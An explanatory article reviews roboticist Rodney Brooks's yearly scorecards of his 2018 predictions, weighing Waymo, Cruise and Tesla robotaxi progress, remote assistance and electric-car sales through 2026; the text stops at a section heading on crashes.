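# Rodney Brooks's 2022 predictions scorecard on robotaxis, Tesla Full Self-Driving and deep learning

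## What did Brooks predict in 2018, and how does he grade himself?

Rodney Brooks is a roboticist and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who grades his own predictions in public once a year. Brooks's *My Dated Predictions* (2018), a blog post of January 1, 2018, put dates on 43 statements about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human space travel. He promised to review them every New Year's Day until 2050, when he will be 95. The fourth of these yearly scorecards, Brooks's *Predictions Scorecard, 2022 January 01* (2022), gives his grades as of the end of 2021. By then Waymo, a Google company, and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM), had each carried passengers in cars with nobody at the wheel. Tesla was selling driving software under the name Full Self-Driving, and large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text to predict what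 comes next, were drawing a lot of excitement. Brooks thought people were making too much of all of it.

Brooks joined MIT's faculty in 1984, directed its AI laboratory from 1997 to 2003 and then ran the larger laboratory that succeeded it until 2007 (Wladawsky-Berger, 2025). His companies include iRobot, which makes the Roomba vacuum cleaner, Rethink Robotics and Robust.AI. In the 2022 scorecard, he counted six AI and robotics companies that he had founded, asked whether he could be unbiased after 45 years in the field, and answered "Probably not." He still has a commercial interest in the field through Robust.AI, which makes mobile robots for warehouses and factories. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) contrasted Waymo's dependence on remote staff with his own firm's robots, which have no remote operators. A warehouse is a much easier place for a robot to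 work than a San Francisco street, so the comparison is weak evidence about Waymo.

### Why he expected everything to take longer

The 2018 post is mostly an argument about adoption. Brooks wrote that people tend to underestimate how long a technology takes to spread after somebody has shown that it works. He ranked technologies roughly by how far along they were. An idea that nobody had demonstrated even in a laboratory was a very long way off, even if physics allowed it. One that existed only as a prototype was still a long way off. A technology might come fairly soon only if a version was already in wide use and the remaining work was evolutionary, and even then people might not want it. Electric cars were among the easier cases, because most of an electric car is the same as any other car.

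Brooks used IPv6 as a cautionary tale. Engineers defined this format for internet addresses in 1996 because the old format was running out of numbers. It faced no technical obstacles, yet in 2014, 99% of traffic still used the old format. Brooks admitted that, using his own rules of thumb, he would have predicted universal use of IPv6 by about 2010, so the rules were too optimistic in this case.

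Brooks counted progress on self-driving cars from 1987, when Ernst Dickmanns and his team in Munich had a van drive itself for 20 kilometres on a public freeway. He thought that researchers had spent the thirty years since then on the driving and had done very little work on picking people up, dropping them off, or fitting in with other services. He also doubted that driverless cars would replace ordinary ones one for one. He expected cities to change around them, with special lanes, fenced-off zones and new parking rules, and several of his predictions are about those changes.

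In August 2026 he recast this reasoning. Brooks (2026), in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separated four processes that people confuse:

- A new research idea needs ten to twenty years to reach a solid laboratory demonstration, and sometimes far longer.
- Hype can build within months.
- Deployment at scale typically takes 20 years or more for software, and longer for hardware.
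- Reshaping the economy takes over 50 years of continuous deployment.

His example of slow research is deep learning, which trains neural networks of many layers on examples. The first computational model of a neuron dates from 1943 and the kind used in today's networks from 1960, but deep networks did not become the main method for labelling images until 2012. Large language models came a decade later. His example of slow deployment is the self-driving car. He cites one in Munich in 1987, his own first ride in a Google prototype in 2012, and a Waymo fleet licensed for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco in 2026, which he considers tiny compared with the number of cars in the city.

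The scheme fits the cases Brooks picked. When a reader asked whether the cycles were getting shorter, he replied that this was the mistake of thinking "this time is different", which restates his view without defending it. An awkward case for the scheme is SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket, whose launches grew by 38% a year for eight years. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) listed that growth among the things he had missed.

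### What "driverless" means

Engineers grade driving automation from 0 to 5. At Level 2, the car steers and controls its speed, but a human must supervise at all times. At Level 4, the car can drive without a human, but only in set areas and conditions. A robotaxi carries passengers for hire with no human driver on board.

In practice, self-driving cars often involve people who don't look like drivers. A safety driver is an employee inside the car who can take over or stop it. Tesla calls this person a "safety monitor" when they sit in the passenger seat. Remote assistance is help from someone outside the car, who responds to its requests for information or suggests a path but doesn't steer it. For instance, Waymo's cars have sometimes sent requests for a person to confirm what to do at an intersection where the traffic lights had failed.

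The 2018 table uses the word "driverless" without defining it, so it was not clear at first how much of this Brooks would tolerate. A year later Brooks (2019), in *Predictions Scorecard*, explained that it meant no human driver in the vehicle "or even operating it remotely", which arguably still allows remote assistance. By 2022 he described the 2018 meaning of "self driving" more strictly, as having nobody in the loop at a company office, nobody in a chase car, and nobody in either front seat ready to intervene. He may well have meant this all along, but readers of the original table could not have known it.

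As a second test, Brooks wrote in 2018 that the milestones were about "viable sustainable businesses" and not demonstrations. Only the parking garage line of the car table includes the word "profitable", so for the other lines readers have to remember this condition from the paragraph above the table. He also conceded to a commenter that the predictions had a US bias, since he was mostly arguing with people in the United States.

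### NET, BY and the colours

Each prediction has one or more of three labels. NET ("no earlier than") means that something will not happen before the stated year. BY means that it will happen by the end of the stated year. NIML ("not in my lifetime") means that it will not happen before 2050. In the 2019 scorecard, Brooks added colours to show how each prediction had turned out.

| Label | Green (accurate) | Red (too pessimistic) | Blue (too optimistic) |
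|---|---|---|---|
| NET 2021 | It has not happened by the end of 2020 | It happens in 2020 or earlier | Optional: it still has not happened years later |
| BY 2021 | It happens by the end of 2021 | Does not arise | It has not happened by the end of 2021 |
| NIML | It has not happened by the end of 2049 | It happens before 2050 | Does not arise |

A NET claim is wrong only if the event happens before the stated date. If the date passes without the event, Brooks marks the claim green, and it stays green even if the event never happens, unless he chooses to recolor it in a lighter blue reserved for such cases. Anyone could fill a column with green by writing NET 2100 for every event. This matters for the cars because 17 of the 18 predictions in that table have only a NET date or NIML. The exception, about a major city banning human drivers from part of its area, also has a BY date of 2031.

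Brooks did not attach probabilities to his dates. A reader from Metaculus, a forecasting website, asked in 2018 whether each date marked a 50% chance. Brooks answered that he was "100% sure" the NET events would not come sooner, and that this would make him easy to score. One early arrival would indeed refute the claim, but readers can't check how well calibrated he is if he is certain every time. If he had said 80%, they could eventually have checked whether about four in five such claims came true. He seems to have recognized that NET was the safer label, since he told another reader that his only worry was having used too many BYs.

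### A freeway lane, a garage and electric cars

Brooks predicted that the first freeway lane reserved for cars in driverless mode would come no earlier than 2021. He had in mind the left lane of Highway 101 between San Francisco and Silicon Valley. None appeared, and in *Predictions Scorecard, 2021 January 01*, Brooks (2021) called himself "technically correct". A year later he regraded the prediction as too optimistic. The lanes on 101 were being rebuilt as toll lanes, with nothing to help self-driving cars. A US consortium had worked on automated highways in 1997, but in his account such projects disappeared once companies believed that cars would soon manage without special roads.

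The self-parking garage is a similar case. Drivers would leave the car at the entrance, and it would park itself in a tighter space than a human could use (NET 2023). Nobody was working on that either, and in the 2022 scorecard Brooks asked, "do I really deserve credit for predicting they wouldn't happen for a while?" He deserves little, because he had expected the industry to take an easier route that he favoured, and it didn't. Yet Brooks (2023) marked the garage prediction correct, unlike the lane prediction, though the two seem to share the same mistake. He remarked that Tesla's software was probably good enough for the job but that no one was pursuing it.

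The electric car prediction is a better test, because sales figures exist and many people disagreed with him. Brooks predicted that fully electric cars would reach 30% of US car sales no earlier than 2027. In 2021 a critic cited this as proof that he was a pessimist whose views on self-driving cars shouldn't be trusted. Brooks replied that the share had been 1.7% in 2020 and would need to double four times in seven years. That is about right, since four doublings would bring it to 27.2%. To reach 30% by the end of 2027, the share would have to grow about 51% a year. To prove him wrong, it would have to reach 30% by the end of 2026, which meant growing about 61% a year for six years.

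For two years the share grew even faster than that. It was 3.2% in 2021 and 5.8% in 2022, and in January 2023 Brooks said he might have been too pessimistic by a year. Then growth slowed. The share was 7.2% in 2023 and under 8.5% in 2025, despite a record 10.5% in one quarter, when buyers hurried to use government subsidies before they ended. In five years the share had doubled a little more than twice. In July 2026 Brooks marked the prediction as correct and added that it was "probably wildly optimistic".

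In January 2024, with electric car sales slowing, Brooks (2024) wrote that his 30% prediction was now "at risk". But slow sales can only make a NET claim safer, so he was reading his date as an estimate of when electric cars would reach 30%, much as he had with the freeway lane. Judged as estimates, his dates for the lane, the garage and the electric cars were all too early, which the green marks don't show.

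### The forecasts he was arguing against

A NET date is useful if other people were confidently predicting earlier ones, and Brooks has a strong case that they were. In March 2017 he copied a list from a website showing when car makers, suppliers and ride companies forecast that Level 4 or 5 self-driving cars would be available (Level 5 cars can drive anywhere, in any conditions). In the 2022 scorecard he wrote that 17 of the 23 forecast dates had passed, and that none of those forecasts had come true or was "even close to happening". Audi, for example, had forecast full autonomy for 2017. Some companies had already backed away from their forecasts. Brooks (2020), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2020 January 01*, noted that Daimler's chairman said in 2014 that fully autonomous vehicles could be ready by 2025, but that the company announced a "reality check" in November 2019.

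The totals differ between posts. In January 2021 Brooks counted 12 of 21 forecasts as expired, with three more due that year, which would make 15 of 21 a year later, not 17 of 23. He had said that a couple of forecasts did not fit on his slide, so perhaps he added them afterwards. Either way, the list shows that the executives were much too early. It can't show that Brooks's own dates were well chosen, since someone who said "never" would have beaten the executives by the same margin.

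He also borrowed a longer history from Peter Norton's book *Autonorama*. At the 1939 World's Fair, GM promised autonomous vehicles by 1960, and it repeated the promise in 1964. In 2010, GM and the Chinese car maker SAIC promised them by 2030, and GM's 2017 sustainability report had the slogan "Zero Crashes. Zero Emissions. Zero Congestion." These examples show a recurring hope, but they aren't all failed predictions, because the 2030 date has not arrived and the slogan has no date.

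### Errors in the record, and the changes of July 2026

Brooks made some small errors in his record-keeping. The 2022 scorecard lists five predictions as green, "with no new ones in January 2020", in a sentence he wrote for the 2020 scorecard and copied into the next two. In 2023 he counted 14 greens, 4 of them new, which implies that there were ten in January 2022. He also dated the first driverless taxi service in a major US city NET (no earlier than) 2022 in the original post, but the 2022 table and later ones have NET 2021, which is easier to satisfy. In January 2026 he still stated that he had never changed the text of the columns that include these dates.

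Brooks made a more deliberate change in the 2025 scorecard, adding a category called "hemming and hawing". He uses it when something appears to have happened well before his date but is not, in his view, what everyone had promised, usually because humans are helping out of sight. His reason is understandable, given how companies have used the word "driverless". But the category also means he doesn't have to mark a prediction red when the event seems to have happened earlier than he predicted, and he alone decides which predictions go there.

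Then in July 2026 he retired the long tables and coloured seven predictions before their dates. Six were NET claims for 2027 or 2028. The seventh was a BY 2026 date for frequent suborbital tourist flights, which he conceded was too optimistic. Some of the early calls were fairly safe, such as the one on electric cars, whose share would have had to triple within months to prove him wrong. Others had almost a year and a half to run, including the claim that driverless taxis would not reach 50 of the 100 biggest US cities before 2028. Brooks made that claim easier to disprove by loosening his definition to include services with remote human help, though not those with a safety driver in a front seat.

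That left 19 predictions open, none with a date before 2030 and five marked NIML. He says he will mention each when its year comes up, so he will probably still report any surprise before 2028. In his yearly posts he will now also track five newer predictions about the decade to the end of 2035. These have no dates within the decade. At least one, that Waymo and Amazon's Zoox will determine whether self-driving cars succeed in the United States, will be harder to grade than a NET prediction.

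## Did Waymo or Cruise run a driverless taxi service by the end of 2021?

Much of the argument over Brooks's grades concerns one line of his car table, the "first driverless 'taxi' service in a major US city". He allowed the service "dedicated pick up and drop off points", which he pictured as similar to bus stops, and "restrictions on weather and time of day". On January 1, 2022, Brooks marked the prediction correct. He wrote that such a service "still didn't happen in any meaningful way, even in Chandler", the suburb of Phoenix, Arizona, where Waymo carried passengers. He added that his date now looked "wildly optimistic".

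The grade is defensible, mainly because Chandler isn't a major city. But Brooks based it on other reasons, that staff helped the cars remotely and that the number of rides was small. His use of remote help as a criterion has made his grading hard to follow ever since.

### What the two companies were running

*Waymo begins fully driverless rides in Arizona* (Bloomberg News, 2020) reports that in the summer of 2019, Waymo began carrying a few hundred "early riders" without safety drivers, under agreements not to discuss their trips. New Atlas reported that early in 2020, only 5–10% of the rides taken by a select group in Phoenix had no driver. On October 8, 2020, Waymo opened the driverless service to the general public (Waymo, 2020). It started with existing members of its ride service, who could now bring friends and family, and planned to admit more people over the following weeks (announcement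 quoted in Brasuell, *Waymo One Now Offering Fully Autonomous Rides to the General Public*, 2020).

Members of the public were riding around Chandler with nobody in the driver's seat before 2021 began. Brooks accepted this but objected that the cars were in constant contact with people at Waymo's base, that rescue vehicles sometimes brought out a human driver, and that the rides were too few to be anything but a "giant cash drain". A year earlier, he had written that Waymo was aiming for 100 rides a week by the end of 2020.

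Waymo was further behind in San Francisco. In August 2021 it invited residents to join a "research-focused" tester programme (Waymo, *Welcoming our first riders in San Francisco*, 2021). Brooks noticed a safety driver's hands and knees in the company's promotional video and complained that Waymo had conveniently failed to mention this person. He was right about the driver, but it wasn't a secret, since AFP's *Waymo to extend robotaxi service in San Francicso* (2021) reported that August that each car had a specialist on board for backup. By around the turn of the year, Waymo had given rides to hundreds of San Franciscans, and tens of thousands more had signed up (Waymo, 2022). The company announced only later that it would start removing the specialists, according to Robotics 24/7's *Waymo to Remove Drivers as Part of San Francisco Autonomous Ride Hailing*.

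Cruise had made less progress than Waymo. In December 2020 it was testing what headlines called fully driverless cars in the Sunset, a quiet residential district of San Francisco. Each car had an employee in the passenger seat who could stop it, and another employee monitored it remotely. In November 2021 Cruise made its first pickup with no one in the front. The passenger worked for Cruise and had not been allowed to bring a three-year-old along. Two colleagues talked to the passenger through the car, and a camera operator waited at each end of the trip. Brooks called this an important step but still "a long long way from real deployment", which seems fair.

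### Nine questions for reporters

In January 2021, Brooks listed nine questions for reporters to ask any company that said it was testing driverless cars. He could answer hardly any of them about Cruise's November 2021 pickup. He didn't know how far the car had driven by itself, whether a chase car was following, or whether the car could have stopped anywhere else. He got more answers in May 2022, when he rode in Cruise's cars himself, as he described in *No front seat occupants; adventures in autonomous ride services* (Brooks, 2022). A dash in the table marks a question he doesn't answer in his posts.

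| Brooks's question | Waymo in Chandler, 2021 | Cruise in San Francisco, May 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Is there an employee in the car who can intervene? | No | No |
| Can a remote person monitor or direct it, and how many cars does each person watch? | Yes; Waymo would not say that anyone watched more than one car | Staff could speak to passengers; otherwise – |
| Does a chase car follow it? | – (rescue vehicles could bring a driver) | – (staff came out to a stuck car) |
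| Are the hours limited? | – | 10:30 pm to 5 am |
| Does bad weather matter? | – | Yes, with no service on some nights |
| Which area and streets does it cover? | The Chandler area | Well over half the city, but not the busiest districts |
| Can it stop anywhere, even 3 metres further on? | – | The app chose the spot, and the car did not respond to waving |
| Can passengers change the destination or get out early? | – | – |
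| Can passengers talk to the car itself? | – | Apparently not; it played fixed announcements |

Several of these questions don't bear on the prediction, because Brooks had explicitly allowed limits on hours, weather and stopping places. A service that ran only on clear nights between marked stops could still have proved him wrong. The first three questions matter most because they are about who is helping the car. Waymo refused to give a ratio of staff to cars, so it may have moved one driver per car from the front seat to an office.

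### NET 2021 or NET 2022?

Brooks used NET 2022 in his original post and his January 2021 table, but NET 2021 in his January 2022 table. A qualifying service that started in 2021 would have refuted the original prediction but not the later version.

The change looks like a copying error. Brooks waited until January 2022 to mark the prediction correct, which fits NET 2022 but is a year late for NET 2021. It doesn't affect the grade, because Waymo opened its Chandler service to the public in October 2020. If that service counts, Brooks was wrong under either date. Cruise's first pickup came in 2021, but it was a ride for one employee, so it doesn't count as a taxi service.

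### How remote assistance works

In the posts of 2025 and 2026, Brooks describes the help that Waymo's cars get in enough detail to piece together the steps:

1. The car comes to something its software can't settle alone, such as a dark traffic light or a parked truck, and sends a request to Waymo's staff.
2. A person looks at images from the car's cameras.
3. That person sends back an instruction, for example to ignore the missing green light or to go around the truck.
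4. The car's own software works out the movement and controls the steering, accelerator and brakes.
5. If advice isn't enough, somebody goes to the car. Waymo pays gig workers about $20 through an app called Honk for jobs such as closing a door that a customer left open, and tow truck operators use the same app.

Brooks thinks he watched this happen in November 2025. A large FedEx truck was unloading a pallet outside his house when an empty Waymo came down the hill and started to squeeze past. He walked toward the car three times to make it back up. It sat still for a while, turned to an angle of about 45 degrees, paused, and drove away uphill. He inferred that a remote worker had picked a spot on the road for it, probably with a mouse, and that the software had planned the rest.

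Waymo's account is compatible with this. Waymo's *Sharing our safety framework for fully autonomous operations* (2020) described its public service as having no human driver controlling the car, "either in the vehicle or remotely". Brooks agrees that the remote staff don't steer. He describes their input as advice that overrides some of the car's algorithms, and he argues that a service relying on it falls short of Level 4. Waymo's Chandler service arguably met his 2019 definition of driverless, which ruled out remote driving, but clearly failed his 2022 definition, which ruled out any remote help.

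### How much help is too much?

On Hacker News, a discussion site popular with programmers, sashank_1509 and benreesman (2025) were among those who thought Waymo's cars could drive themselves. sashank_1509 objected that Brooks could always set a stricter standard. Even if Waymo's cars needed help only once every 1,000 miles, Brooks could apply that rate to the about 3.26 trillion miles Americans drive each year and say that 3.26 billion interventions meant the cars still weren't driving themselves. On this view, he could keep claiming he was right until Waymo disconnected its cars from the internet.

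Another commenter went further and called the grading dishonest, but cited as evidence a remark Brooks had made about a different prediction. The more useful replies proposed a threshold. A commenter called tsimionescu argued that if cars needed help every mile or two, they would tie up roughly one worker for every one or two cars, and so wouldn't really be self-driving. If they needed help every 20 to 100 miles, and signaled for it, the commenter said, one worker could look after dozens of cars and Waymo would have succeeded.

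Nobody outside the companies seems to know which case applies. In January 2025 Brooks cited reports of an intervention every one to two miles, and a year later he wrote that people believed it was every few miles. In calvinfo's later thread, *2026 Predictions Scorecard*, one commenter countered with Waymo's 2024 California filings, which showed about 10,000 miles per "disengagement". Another, who claimed to have worked on such systems, replied that a disengagement means a full return to manual control, so remote advice doesn't count. If so, the California figure can't show which case applies.

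The objection to Brooks's standard is strong. If any remote human disqualifies a car, one that is constantly supervised counts the same as one that needs help once a week. His second question, about how many cars each person watches, was a better test because the answer would show whether the company had saved the driver's labour. This is also why he thinks remote help matters, since it reduces the economic advantage of having no driver. Waymo wouldn't say in 2021 how many cars each person watched, so Brooks had good reason to doubt that its service was driverless, but not enough to be certain.

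### Cruise's rise and closure

Brooks took three Cruise rides late on May 26, 2022, with Mohamed Amer, a co-founder of his company Robust.AI. The front seats were empty and the rides were free. The first trip covered 4.8 miles to reach a place 2.5 miles away, apparently to avoid traffic. When other vehicles passed on the right, the car braked so hard that a driver behind also had to brake heavily, which reminded Brooks of teaching his children to drive. For the third ride, the car stopped beside a construction site and did not respond when they waved from an empty parking space about 30 feet away, so they had to walk along a traffic lane to reach it. Three days earlier, a car carrying Amer had got stuck at an intersection and people had to come and rescue it.

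Brooks (2023), in *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, called Cruise a "truly driverless taxi service" and congratulated the company, which had begun charging for rides. He was fairly impressed and thought the cars were good enough for somewhere like a large retirement community, though he wouldn't use them instead of Uber. Cruise had only about 32 vehicles and was losing $5 million a day, or roughly $156,000 per vehicle, although much of that was presumably spent on development. Brooks thought profitability was decades away.

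If Cruise's service was truly driverless, the first such service in a major US city arrived in 2022, the earliest year Brooks's original prediction allowed. That would make it one of his best predictions, and his January 2022 remark that he had been wildly optimistic would have been wrong within months. But in January 2024 he reversed himself. He wrote that people might think a driverless service had come to San Francisco in 2023, but that Cruise had now admitted humans were intervening a few percent of the time, and he assumed the same of Waymo. The admission was new information, so he was entitled to change his mind, though he had known since 2022 that Cruise's staff could speak to passengers and rescue stuck cars.

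By then Cruise had stopped carrying passengers. Emergency vehicles had hit its cars at night because, in Brooks's account, the cars reacted only to flashing lights they could detect directly, while human drivers also notice the reflections. Brooks had a frightening ride in 2023 when his Cruise car froze in an intersection in the path of an oncoming vehicle, whose driver slowed down in time. The Los Angeles Times recounted the ride in *Excited about AI and self-driving cars?* (2024). Then, in October 2023, a human-driven car struck a pedestrian and threw them in front of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit the person too, as a human driver probably would have, but unlike a human driver, it then dragged them about 20 feet while trying to pull off the road.

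GM suspended Cruise's service later that year and shut it down in December 2024, after nearly a decade and $10 billion. The company cited the time and cost of expanding, as well as growing competition. Cruise's history is the best support for Brooks's insistence in 2018 on sustainable businesses over demonstrations, because its cars drove well enough to sell rides but the company never came close to covering its costs.

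### Waymo's growth

Waymo expanded instead. In December 2022, it opened a round-the-clock driverless service between downtown Phoenix and the city's airport, so it no longer operated only in a suburb (Waymo, 2022). It delivered more than 700,000 trips in 2023 and more than 4 million in 2024, according to Krietzberg, in *Progress & Predictions 2025*. The 2024 total averages about 77,000 trips a week, compared with the 100 a week that Brooks had reported as Waymo's target for the end of 2020.

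In January 2025 Brooks wrote that if Waymo couldn't succeed within two years, he expected no large-scale use of cars with remote helpers for at least another decade or two. Waymo then expanded from San Francisco, Los Angeles and Phoenix to Austin and Atlanta, as it had promised. In August 2025 it had an estimated 1,840 cars in the five cities, including 800 in San Francisco. Its annual revenue was running at about $350 million, though that doesn't show whether it made a profit. Brooks now gave Waymo a good chance of adding Miami, Dallas, Houston, San Antonio and Orlando in 2026, citing its record of keeping promises.

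A power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025 showed how Waymo's cars relied on remote staff. Waymo had designed the cars to treat dark traffic lights as stop signs, as drivers there must, but they sometimes asked a person to confirm. They got through more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but so many sent requests at once that a backlog built up and stationary Waymos blocked intersections. The company paused the service and announced a software update that would let the cars act more decisively in an outage.

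Brooks took this as proof that the cars need a lot of human help, and he worried that in an earthquake phone networks might fail and the gig workers would be looking after themselves. Both points are reasonable. But the backlog also suggests that Waymo had far fewer remote workers than cars. If one person had been watching each car, as Brooks suspected in 2021, the cars might still have been slow at intersections, but requests for help probably wouldn't have gone unanswered in a queue. Waymo is therefore unlikely to have been working that way by the end of 2025.

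Waymo had begun offering rides on some freeways around San Francisco to customers who signed up for them, but Brooks noted in July 2026 that it had pulled back from freeway driving on May 19 after several safety incidents. He also blamed its cars for traffic jams that lasted several hours across the north of the city on July 4, when crowds came to see the fireworks. He still expected Waymo to reach ten cities by the end of the year.

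### The predictions about 50 cities and arbitrary pickups

In July 2026, Brooks marked his 50-city prediction correct under the loosened definition. He reasoned that even if Waymo doubled from five cities to ten in 2026, it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to prove him wrong, and he had not heard the company say it would try. Amazon's Zoox, the only other operator he counted, served small areas of San Francisco and Las Vegas. His early judgment is very likely to prove correct.

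His prediction about taxis with arbitrary pickup and drop-off points in a major US city, "even in a restricted geographical area", is harder to judge. He dated it no earlier than 2032, but in January 2025 he admitted that Waymo had a service in San Francisco that "looks and feels like this", eight years early. He did not concede, because humans were in the loop and Waymo's choice of stopping places was less flexible than a human driver's. The second reason has some force, since the cars sometimes dropped him half a block from home in the rain, and in two dozen rides in 2025 they rarely stopped right at his house. However, his house is on a very steep, narrow street, and his prediction only required a service in a restricted area.

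Brooks seems to regard this prediction, dated 2032, as settled. In July 2026 he counted six car predictions still open, with dates from 2031 to 2045, but the table has seven if this one is included. Its most likely grade is "hemming and hawing", because of the remote staff. Yet he had just accepted remote help for the 50 cities, where it couldn't hurt his score. If he accepted it here too, this prediction should be red, and too pessimistic by about eight years.

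## How did Tesla's Full Self-Driving compare with what Tesla had promised?

In April 2019 Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, said the company would have "one million robo-taxis" on the road in 2020, with rides much cheaper than Uber's or Lyft's. Brooks and Kai-Fu Lee, an AI investor who used to run Google's business in China, agreed on Twitter to eat every Tesla robotaxi on the road at the end of 2020. Brooks reported in January 2021 that there were none, and a year later that there were still none.

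Musk's figure of a million taxis was less absurd than it sounds, because Tesla planned to use its customers' cars, which would earn money as taxis when their owners didn't need them. The plan required software that could drive with nobody in the car, which Tesla didn't have. In July 2020 Musk forecast Level 5 autonomy by the end of the year, and in December he forecast full autonomy in 2021. Brooks said these forecasts had helped raise Tesla's share price, but he gave no figures.

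### What the software could do in 2021

By 2021 Tesla had customers testing a beta version of Full Self-Driving (FSD) on public roads. The beta could steer through city streets, stop at traffic lights and make turns, but the owner had to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and be ready to take over at any moment. Tesla chose which owners could join partly by scoring how safely they drove. In the autumn of 2021, it recalled nearly 12,000 cars with the beta.

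In November 2020, Tesla told California's Department of Motor Vehicles that the city-streets feature was a Level 2 system, which a human must always supervise, and that it expected the final release to stay at Level 2. A few weeks later, Musk forecast full autonomy for 2021.

Brooks didn't mention this letter in the 2022 scorecard. He pointed instead to a Tesla feature that let people play video games on the front touchscreen while the car was moving. The US car safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), began examining the feature in December 2021, and Tesla soon agreed to block it. Brooks took this as a sign that FSD was "still not fully self driving".

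Brooks was right about FSD, but the in-car games are poor evidence for it. NHTSA was worried about distracted drivers in roughly 580,000 Teslas, and only a small fraction of those had the beta. Playing a game while driving one of the others would have been dangerous however good the beta was. NHTSA had opened a more serious inquiry in August 2021, after Teslas hit vehicles at emergency scenes, but it concerned Autopilot, Tesla's simpler driver-assistance software.

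Tesla's letter is better evidence because it is about the software in question. Tesla did have a reason to rate its software low, because California requires permits and reports from companies that test cars above Level 2. But the rating matches Tesla's instructions to its customers to keep supervising.

### A date that Brooks never gave

None of the predictions in Brooks's 2018 table is about FSD. In the comments under the 2022 scorecard, a reader asked for a "no earlier than" date for FSD, or any other camera-only system, to manage a safe and provably driverless car in a substantial part of a major US city. The reader guessed that tens of thousands of Tesla fans expected FSD to be ready in 2022 or 2023. Brooks didn't answer in the comments.

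It is a pity that Brooks gave no date, because it would have been one of his more informative predictions. Tesla was making the boldest claims in the industry with the most unusual equipment. Waymo and Zoox supplement their cameras with radar and with lidar, which measures distances with laser light, and many people disagreed about whether cameras alone would be enough. A date would have tested Brooks's judgement on that question better than the eating pledge, which could not test it because its deadline was December 2020.

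In January 2023 Brooks cited a review of FSD in a neighbourhood of Jacksonville, Florida, with Chuck Cook, an airline pilot and Tesla enthusiast who tested it rigorously in his own car. Musk had sent engineers to work with Cook and tune the software for the area, but it was still unreliable there in many circumstances. Brooks reasoned that if a system sometimes fails, the driver has to pay attention all the time, so the system doesn't do what its name implies. He still put the number of Tesla robotaxis at "solidly zero". Tesla was then charging $15,000 for FSD, and California was fighting the company in court over the name.

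The Jacksonville test covered only one neighbourhood, but it is more persuasive because Tesla's engineers had tuned the software there, giving it an advantage it wouldn't have had elsewhere. Brooks's reasoning about attention also holds up. Tesla now calls the product "FSD (Supervised)", and owners must still watch the road. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counted a record 236 crashes involving Tesla's driver-assistance systems in July 2026, four of them fatal, though the count includes Autopilot and isn't adjusted for the increase in users.

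Brooks's business advice has held up less well. He wrote that selling $15,000 software that doesn't give the driver full confidence was "not a winning business strategy" outside the tech bubble. By the third quarter of 2026, FSD (Supervised) had 1.74 million active subscriptions, 67% more than a year earlier, and over 75% of new Teslas delivered in North America came with one, according to 苏 (2026), in *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华”*. Many ordinary drivers are evidently willing to pay for a system they have to supervise. These figures don't show that the old price was a good idea, because a subscription is a much smaller commitment than $15,000.

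### Austin, 2025

Tesla finally began a robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Kothari's *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* gives the original fleet as 10 to 12 Model Y cars, though Brooks put it at 30. Each car had a safety monitor, who sometimes had to move from the passenger seat to the driver's seat. Brooks observed in January 2026 that the car was then just a regular Tesla with a person driving it. Tesla had reported at least seven accidents by October 2025.

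In October 2025 Musk said the service would have 500 cars in Austin by the end of the year. In November he said Tesla would double the fleet, which by Brooks's calculation meant 60 cars. Musk had also wanted to add Phoenix, San Francisco, Miami, Las Vegas, Dallas and Houston by the end of 2025, but Brooks wrote that Tesla was not operating the service in any of them. In mid-December, confusing reports described Model Ys driving around Austin with nobody inside, but paying customers still rode with human monitors.

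Brooks concluded that Tesla had "put on a facade of being operational" and was "not on a path to becoming a real service". The first claim was fair, because Tesla's taxi service had an employee in every car, but the second was a forecast. He was also sceptical about the Cybercab, Tesla's planned taxi without a steering wheel, as most people would have been given Musk's record. He thought it was "years away from any realistic deployment" and might never arrive, because humanoid robots would distract Musk.

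### Driverless Teslas in 2026

About eight months later, on September 3, 2026, Tesla launched the Cybercab, sending dozens of the gold-coloured cars, which have no steering wheel or pedals, onto the streets of Austin (Condon, 2026, *Musk launches steering-wheel-free taxi service*, Associated Press). By then Tesla had more than 200 cars operating without safety drivers in six cities in Texas and Florida, according to the monitoring site RobotaxiTracker. Waymo had more than 4,000 cars in 14 cities.

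This makes one of Brooks's remarks from July 2026 look doubtful. When he excluded services with safety drivers from his 50-city prediction, he wrote that he was aiming at Tesla's gold-painted taxis, all of which had a human driver on board or following in another car. He may have been right about the gold cars, which weren't carrying the public yet, and Tesla has been testing Cybercabs with steering wheels and human supervisors. But the taxis that were carrying the public were Model Ys, and some of those had nobody from Tesla inside. In late July, Tesla reported 380,000 miles without safety monitors, according to *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million* (James, 2026). Chase cars may still have followed those taxis, since Tesla uses "unsupervised" to describe only who is in the vehicle.

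By August 20, Bonk (2026), in *Tesla's Robotaxi fleet might finally be driving around Austin unsupervised*, thought that the Austin fleet appeared to be running fully autonomously. Tesla's own mileage figures show how quickly the service then grew:

| Date in 2026 | Total miles reported by Tesla | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Late July | 380,000 | James |
| September 3 | Over 1 million | James |
| End of September | Nearly 2 million | 苏 |
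| December 2 | Over 10 million | Kothari |

Kothari noted that Tesla hadn't said whether the latest figure includes miles with a supervisor. The earlier figures counted only driverless miles, and the total doubled about every four weeks in each of the three intervals. Adding supervised miles would probably have caused a jump, so the latest figure may exclude them too. Even 10 million miles is a small fraction of Waymo's total, which had passed 200 million by August.

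Kothari's *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas* reported in November that the service now covers Austin, Dallas, Houston, Fort Worth, San Antonio, Tampa, Orlando and Miami. The Cybercab runs only in Austin and Dallas, and is due in Miami on December 10. Tesla also operates in the San Francisco Bay Area, but with a supervising driver in each car because of California's rules. Brooks's description from January therefore still applies in California but is out of date in Texas and Florida.

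The size of the fleet is less certain. RobotaxiTracker, which relies on public data and reports from riders, counted more than 1,300 vehicles in early December. In *Tesla Registers 1,107 Cybercabs in Texas*, Hale (2026) reported that riders had logged only 518 of the 1,107 Cybercabs on the Texas register in late November. Tesla had registered 285 of the 1,107 in one day, so many were probably not in service yet.

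### Crashes and remote drivers

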